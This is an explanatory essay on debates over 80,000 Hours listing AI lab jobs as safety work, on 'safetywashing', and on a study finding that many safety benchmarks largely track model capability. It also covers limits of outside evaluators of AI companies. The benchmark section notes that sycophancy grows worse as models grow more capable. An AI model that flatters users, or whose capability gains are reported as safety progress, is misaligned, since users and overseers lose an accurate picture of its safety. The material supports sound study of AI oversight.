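Around May 2023, Ellen wrote privately to 80,000 Hours to complain that its job board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, and quoted from the advertisements. An IT support engineer at OpenAI would look after Mac computers, the local network and audiovisual equipment, and a full-stack software engineer would "build and deploy powerful AI systems and products". Anthropic wanted a technical product manager to prototype products quickly, and a "prompt engineer and librarian" to document good ways of doing tasks "relevant to our customers". The board described its jobs as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems, and did not warn readers about either company's past conduct. Ellen guessed that at least half of the people who saw the listings knew little about that conduct.

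The letter also accused the labs of what Ellen called "align-washing". Even if a recruit did useful alignment research, the lab could advertise it to appear careful about safety, and so avoid stricter rules and attract more idealistic engineers. On this argument, an employee who does real research under an accurate job title may still help to mislead people. Ellen gave no example of a regulator or recruit whom a lab had won over this way.

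The advertisements are firmer evidence than Habryka had offered because anyone could read them, but they do not show a lab disguising its vacancies. OpenAI's advertisement for IT support described the job as IT support. 80,000 Hours created the connection with safety through the category it put the job in and its promise that it had handpicked every role. Bowerman had publicly explained a year earlier that some roles were listed for career capital, but someone who went straight from a listing to an application form would not have seen his comment.

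80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs, for a full-stack engineer on a "human data" team, because it looked more focused on capabilities than the original posting had. Ellen thought little else had changed and published the letter in February 2024. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that the organisation did not think technical safety research at the labs did net harm, and that for some readers a lab could be the best career step "even in non-safety roles". Hilton wrote that this was the core reason for listing the jobs. Conor, a colleague, added that since mid-2023 the listings for leading labs had linked to an article on the risks of working there. The links had disappeared by accident a few weeks earlier, and nobody had noticed until Ellen complained. 80,000 Hours restored them and also took down the prompt engineer role. Ellen thanked Conor but still wanted the staff to address the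 reasons for thinking their advice did harm.

### "It's complicated"

The article behind those links was 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab*, a career review from June 2023 whose overall recommendation was "it's complicated". A job at a leading lab might be the most useful one available to some readers and very harmful for others. 80,000 Hours thought a careful lab could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe, while a careless or unlucky one could cause it. It wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", but it was unsure whether any of them was striking the right balance and would not recommend one over another. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the choice of lab mattered a great deal and urged 80,000 Hours to be more opinionated.

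On capabilities, 80,000 Hours concluded that advancing them broadly was "probably harmful", though many junior roles would do no harm. It guessed that it was right to recommend some potentially harmful roles anyway, and said it could easily change its mind. It warned readers off several kinds of work unless they felt very good about the lab:

- making the training of very large models more efficient
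- marketing and commercialisation
- fundraising.

Much of the advice on limiting the harm came from the survey. The review advised readers to discuss a role with other people before accepting it, consider how the lab would publish their work, spend time with safety researchers elsewhere, and speak up when something seemed wrong. It also advised them to stay financially and psychologically able to leave, ideally with savings for six to twelve months. People who are unusually sensitive to incentives or social pressure were advised not to work at a lab.

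The review repeated the warning that colleagues can change a person's views, but gave it less weight because 80,000 Hours had the impression that the labs were "increasingly concerned about the risks". The critics argue that labs have an interest in creating this kind of impression, and the review cited no decision by a lab to support it. 80,000 Hours disclosed in a footnote that Karnofsky, whose article it linked to, had co-founded Open Philanthropy, its largest funder. By March 2022 Open Philanthropy had given 80,000 Hours over $9.8 million, according to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* entry. Karnofsky is also married to Anthropic's president, which gave 80,000 Hours an indirect connection to that lab. The connection is a reason to check the review's view of the labs against other evidence, but the review also told readers that capabilities work was probably harmful, which would be unlikely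 if it were meant to help Anthropic.

Replying to Hilton in 2024, Ellen objected to one of the review's arguments that faster progress might be good, namely that it could keep less careful developers out of the field. Any of the three competing labs could say the same about the others, and Ellen asked whether OpenAI's speed with ChatGPT had stopped Google from starting new AI projects. In 2023, Campos had made much the same complaint about scaling policies. The two critics had found the same argument used by labs that wanted to keep scaling and by an adviser explaining why it might be all right to help them.

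### Would someone less careful take the job?

A commenter on Ellen's letter argued that if someone worried about safety turns down a job at a lab, someone a little less skilled and less concerned will take it. The safety-washing would still happen, "just marginally less effectively", and the lab would have one fewer employee who might persuade the rest. The commenter applied this argument even to capabilities jobs, reasoning that people in those jobs see more of what the lab is developing and are harder to dismiss than a safety specialist whose job is to worry.

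For this to work, the lab must be able to easily find another engineer as good as the recruit, but not one as willing to argue for caution. That may be true of a junior programmer with strong convictions. But Ellen pointed out that 80,000 Hours was sending the labs top candidates, and the better the candidate, the more the lab gains over its second choice. Junior staff are also doubtful advocates for caution. The review said that people would probably not influence many specific decisions unless they were very senior, Expert 4 opposed taking junior capabilities roles in order to lobby from inside, and Habryka had heard of no successes. The commenter also hoped that employees would blow the whistle on dangerous work. Ellen knew of no researcher who had done so at a lab building general AI, and the commenter replied that current systems were not yet dangerous enough to give them a reason.

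Ellen's main reply was that the argument was about one applicant at a time. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending the labs and explained why, a whole community would learn that the work might need restricting. Ellen would rather the labs hired "less talented sketchy-looking people" than have the approval of idealistic ones. Expert 3 had similarly said in passing that each person who joins weakens the signal conscientious people would send by refusing together. Another commenter asked whether being listed by 80,000 Hours improved the labs' reputations. The board's own guidance acknowledges that working for a harmful organisation can unintentionally signal support for it.

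The reply shows that an adviser's choice differs from an applicant's. Expert 8, who most stressed how little one researcher matters, added that this reasoning does not apply to big actors such as labs and funders. An adviser with hundreds of thousands of subscribers is arguably a big actor too, although Expert 8 also thought that everyone 80,000 Hours sent into capabilities work would make little difference compared with the billions of dollars already going into it. Ellen gave no evidence that a boycott would slow a lab down or change public opinion, and a boycott would probably remove the most worried employees first. Neither side said how many people had joined a lab through the board, what work they did there, or whether they had changed any decisions.

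Without those figures, the replacement argument is reasonable for an applicant who knows the risks and has a particular job in mind, but it is a poor defence of listing an IT support job under AI safety without explanation. 80,000 Hours could have kept the job on the board and told readers why it was there. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2024) explains that 80,000 Hours revised the review in May 2024 because events since the first version had made it more concerned about working for the labs.

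## Testing safety claims in job listings and benchmarks, 2024 to 2026

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI's critics got firmer evidence than they had found before. The company had promised 20% of the computing power it then had to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. According to Raymond Arnold, who posts on LessWrong as Raemon, the team got far less than that, and OpenAI closed it when Jan Leike, one of its leaders, left. Until May 2024, OpenAI had also used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. It dropped the practice after a public outcry.

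Raemon collected these events in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, posted on 3 July 2024. He also quoted an account in which Helen Toner, a former board member, said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had repeatedly given the board false information about the company's formal safety processes.

Vaintrob had warned in 2023 that a company might publicise a safety team while giving it little power, but she named no company. A broken promise of computing power is a concrete example that people can judge without agreeing on how to align a superintelligence, though Raemon gave no figure for how much the team received. The agreements also mattered because they made former employees' silence poor evidence that all was well. Raemon guessed that most of the safety researchers who left OpenAI in an earlier wave had signed them.

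### One advertisement, two readings

Raemon wanted 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to stop listing OpenAI's jobs. He accepted that some people might do good there, but thought they would need skills and knowledge of the company that a public job board does not select for. A new safety team would not reassure him, because OpenAI could do the minimum needed to look good. He would reconsider if Altman really left.

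Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise existential safety. But he said the board offered people useful roles and did not endorse organisations. Since the news broke, it had listed only OpenAI's information security jobs and direct safety work, a small share of the company's vacancies. Barnes argued that even a reckless company wants to stop competitors from getting its models, and that the world benefits if it succeeds. He thought the safety jobs could be valuable even if the people in them had little political power. Raemon called the security argument reasonable and focused on the safety jobs.

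Raemon examined an advertisement for a researcher in Alignment Science. The hire would write code for training models, run experiments, build interfaces for the workers who supply human data, and design new ways of using language models in alignment research. The advertisement sought people who wanted to keep powerful AI under human control, but also to "push the frontiers of what state-of-the-art language models can accomplish". Raemon thought it 60% likely that this was a capabilities job with lip service to alignment. He asked Barnes "how would you know" if OpenAI labelled unhelpful jobs "alignment".

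Barnes pointed to the top of the advertisement, which described the team's work as making AI follow human intent even when people can no longer directly supervise it. He did not expect such descriptions to be "straightforward lies", though he declined to give a probability. He said the board already left out some OpenAI jobs that sounded related to safety, because he wasn't confident that they were. He said it would count against listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if it changed its stated goal to put less emphasis on safety.

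Outsiders can check both findings, which is more than most people in this dispute had offered. But the first depends on what counts as relevant, and the second depends on a company announcing that it has changed its mind. Raemon replied that OpenAI's broken promise should already have lowered Barnes's trust in its descriptions. He added that lying was only one possibility. A team might do work on current models that really prepares it for superintelligence, sincerely overestimate how much it is learning, or use the word "alignment" for publicity. These look much the same from outside. Raemon had also cited OpenAI's decision to allow military uses as a broken commitment, but struck that out after Habryka objected that the company had never promised to forbid them.

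Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the post estimated how likely OpenAI jobs were to improve safety. Elizabeth, one of the critics, saw almost no chance that OpenAI had a job in which any qualified person would advance safety faster than capabilities. Another user thought a "safety" job there was 55% likely to have much to do with existential safety and 25% likely to do more good than harm for it. A defender called the first figure too low, citing recent OpenAI papers as obvious attempts at safety research, and said people who took such jobs had generally not ended up on product work against their will. Elizabeth then conceded that OpenAI might produce theoretical safety work that others could use, but still doubted that the company would slow down for safety. Barnes's test addresses whether OpenAI produces useful safety work, but not whether it would slow down.

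### Can a disclaimer undo an endorsement?

When Raemon posted, the board's note on OpenAI said the company was "currently the subject of news stories relating to their safety work". The commenter peterbarnett found this misleading and far too positive, if it referred to the departure of many safety staff. Barnes admitted he had neglected to update it. By 5 July, the note said 80,000 Hours recommended specific positions at OpenAI and not necessarily others. In August, Barnes changed "recommend" to "post", replaced "considerations" about working at a frontier company with "concerns about doing harm", and added a link about OpenAI's treatment of staff.

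Elizabeth thought no wording could solve the problem. She argued that OpenAI is so famous that anyone able to do good safety work there would already know about its jobs, so the listing would mainly affect people who were hesitating, by associating the job with 80,000 Hours' good reputation. She thought a warning might even make the job look better, since readers would assume the board had a strong reason to list something so dangerous. Jeff Kaufman disagreed with some of the wider objections to listing OpenAI, arguing that the right person can do a lot of good in a harmful organisation, but he accepted that advertising these particular safety jobs had little value.

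Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested splitting the 80,000 Hours job board in two, with one section for organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and another for any role that might be useful. Habryka preferred plain criticism, comparing 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which fails at its job if it cannot give bad ratings. He also drafted a note comparing safety work at OpenAI to reducing harm from inside a tobacco company.

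The dispute depended on how readers understood the board, and nobody had surveyed them. Cotton-Barratt said he would think better of the existing approach if fewer than 10% of users took a listing as an endorsement of the employer. The small Twitter poll from 2022 had suggested widespread confusion about why jobs were listed, but it did not measure this. Elizabeth's argument against advertising jobs is strong for famous safety teams but, as she acknowledged, weaker for security jobs, because a security specialist might not otherwise think of applying to an AI company.

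### Ren and colleagues' test for benchmarks

Raemon's question also applies to research results. When a company reports that its new model does better on a safety benchmark (a standard test meant to measure some aspect of safety), the model may simply be more capable. In a 2024 study, Ren and colleagues looked for a way to tell when this is the case. Hendrycks, who had promoted x-risk sheets under Scholl's post, supplied the idea.

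They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the scores on each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test would dominate merely because its scores were more spread out. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. The capabilities score of model *i* is

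*C*ᵢ = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ₁₂

where *z*ᵢⱼ is the model's rescaled score on test *j* and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that test. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Llama-3 70B Instruct, for example, scored 4.58, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

Next, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety benchmark, with higher results always meaning safer. Spearman's correlation measures how well two such rankings agree. It is 100% if they are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. They also compared the safety results with the computing power used to train each model. They treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

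| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
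| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Researchers often use TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, to study truthfulness and deception, but a developer could raise a model's score just by making the model larger, then report progress on honesty. Sycophancy, which seems closer to dishonesty, got worse as models became more capable. Ren and colleagues estimated that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely tracked capabilities. They criticised Google DeepMind for using part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities, and the benchmark's creators had clearly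 presented it as a question-answering comparison.

Their clearest illustration concerns calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. For a model that is right a fraction *p* of the time when its confidence is *c*, the score is the average of

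(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose a weak model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A stronger model that is always 100% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, but its score is much better, at 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 (lower is better). Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and good Brier scores on one large test. The correlation fell to 20.1% when they used the square root of the calibration term alone.

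The Brier score can still help compare two calibration techniques applied to the same model, because the model's accuracy may stay roughly fixed. A high correlation with capabilities makes a benchmark a poor way to compare the safety of models with different capabilities, but the benchmark may still measure something of value. For example, a system may well need to recognise moral considerations to behave well, even if larger models do this better without special effort. In such cases, Ren and colleagues advised working on problems that will persist as models grow. Their advice concerns where to spend effort, not whether a benchmark has value. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since a meaningless test might correlate with nothing.

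The method also cannot show whether a particular company has misled anyone. That would require checking whether the company's new model is safer than its capabilities predict. The correlations may also change with training methods, and Ren and colleagues recommended rechecking them regularly.

Their results complicate Barnes's test for safety teams. A team could publish every year and improve its scores on alignment benchmarks such as MT-Bench, yet achieve little that ordinary scaling would not have achieved. The defender on LessWrong had cited a paper on scalable oversight as obvious safety research. Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI that surpasses its supervisors, and Ren and colleagues found that two datasets commonly used in the field mainly measured capabilities. Critics of the field's methods can cite this finding, but it does not show whether any particular paper helps.

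### Safetywashing without deceit

A similar argument later arose over Anthropic's fellows programme, which trains people in safety research. A LessWrong user complained that two papers from one round were not about safety. One paper presented a way to train models without human labels and reported better results on TruthfulQA, which the user said tests for misconceptions rather than honesty. A defender replied that research often goes somewhere unplanned, so it was a good ratio if about a sixth of projects ended up outside safety and another sixth served both safety and other purposes. Someone else answered that applicants would at least want to know this before joining.

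The defender also argued that safetywashing requires intent, so that "accidental safetywashing" made as little sense as "accidental first-degree murder". Habryka defined the word more broadly, applying it to an AI company's safety research when that research is "substantially skewed by the economical and reputational incentives" of the company. Research could qualify without the researchers realising it, if they kept making mistakes that happened to benefit the company, or if their work as a whole made more sense as a pursuit of the company's interests than as a neutral response to risk. MathiasKB had described something similar in 2022, when he concluded that he had fooled himself about his own job.

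One participant knew several of the researchers, was confident that they cared about safety, and thought "they are wrong" was a simpler explanation than warped motives. The participant argued that if Anthropic were deliberately safetywashing, some sincere employees would have quit and said so. Habryka answered that he had talked to people who worked closely with the company and would describe it as deliberate safetywashing, but that they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic had said it did not plan to enforce these agreements.

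Habryka's definition probably describes how people behave under commercial pressure better than one that requires a deliberate plan, but it is much harder to apply. A critic cannot tell bias from ordinary error in a single mistaken paper, so they would need to show that a company's mistakes tend to favour it. Habryka said this was hard to judge. Ren and colleagues' test does not depend on motive, but it works only for benchmarks.

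In 2025, Joe Rogero extended the worry about self-deception to every job at a frontier lab. When software engineers asked him about working at one, his answer was always "No". He wrote that it is "perniciously easy" to safetywash despite good intentions, because most of the labs' safety work enables or excuses further scaling without solving the hard problems. He credited Anthropic and Google DeepMind with some landmark research, but thought the labs would use any result that could advance capabilities. He also doubted that new employees could usefully blow the whistle, because companies would probably keep the most important information for senior staff and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. He rejected gaining experience as a reason to join, arguing that anyone a lab would hire for machine-learning research could probably already do good research elsewhere.

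80,000 Hours moved towards the critics in August 2024, but its overall verdict did not change, and it continued to recommend some jobs in safety research, governance and security at leading AI companies. The version of its career review that Raemon criticised, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, had described these companies as "increasingly concerned about the risks". In the revision, 80,000 Hours said only that they seemed "at least somewhat concerned". It now thought the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies would probably speed up the development of dangerous systems. It also called the replacement argument fairly weak, because a job offer suggests that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate.

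Rogero and 80,000 Hours agreed about most jobs at the labs but disagreed about the safety jobs. 80,000 Hours guessed that a lot of alignment research reduces risk overall even when it also speeds up AI, and noted that people inside the companies have better access to models and computing power. Rogero thought that whatever they achieved would be too little, too late. Neither had a measurement that could settle this, and 80,000 Hours acknowledged that people disagree sharply about which alignment research has reduced risk.

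### Can outside evaluators check the labs?

Outside testing is an obvious remedy if insiders may deceive themselves. METR (formerly ARC Evals), Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute test companies' models for dangerous abilities. An adviser to the campaign group Control AI argues in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a LessWrong post of March 2026, that these evaluators help the companies more than they restrain them.

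The post's first complaint is that evaluations do little without laws that require outside audits and make companies act on worrying results. Apollo's published plan assumed such laws, but the adviser said none existed and knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked or delayed. The second is that evaluators wait for someone to show that a model is dangerous, when companies should have to prove that their research will not kill everyone. Finally, the adviser disputed the evaluators' independence. AI companies decide who gets access to their models, when and on what terms, and many senior evaluators used to work for them. Unnamed insiders had told the adviser that they would lose access if they publicly criticised a company. METR's chief executive had said in an interview that its work so far did not amount to "meaningful oversight", partly because confidentiality agreements limited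 whom it could alert.

Commenters on the LessWrong post replied that regulations do exist, citing the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. One said evaluators had often been instrumental in getting such laws passed. This corrects the claim that evaluators divert effort from regulation, but the commenter did not say whether any of these laws contains both requirements in Apollo's plan. Others argued that lawmakers find it easier to require tests that already exist. Several disliked the post's use of personal connections, such as an American official having once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. One of these critics thought the point about losing access was a much better criticism. It is the adviser's best argument, because companies could discourage criticism in this way even if every evaluator were honest.
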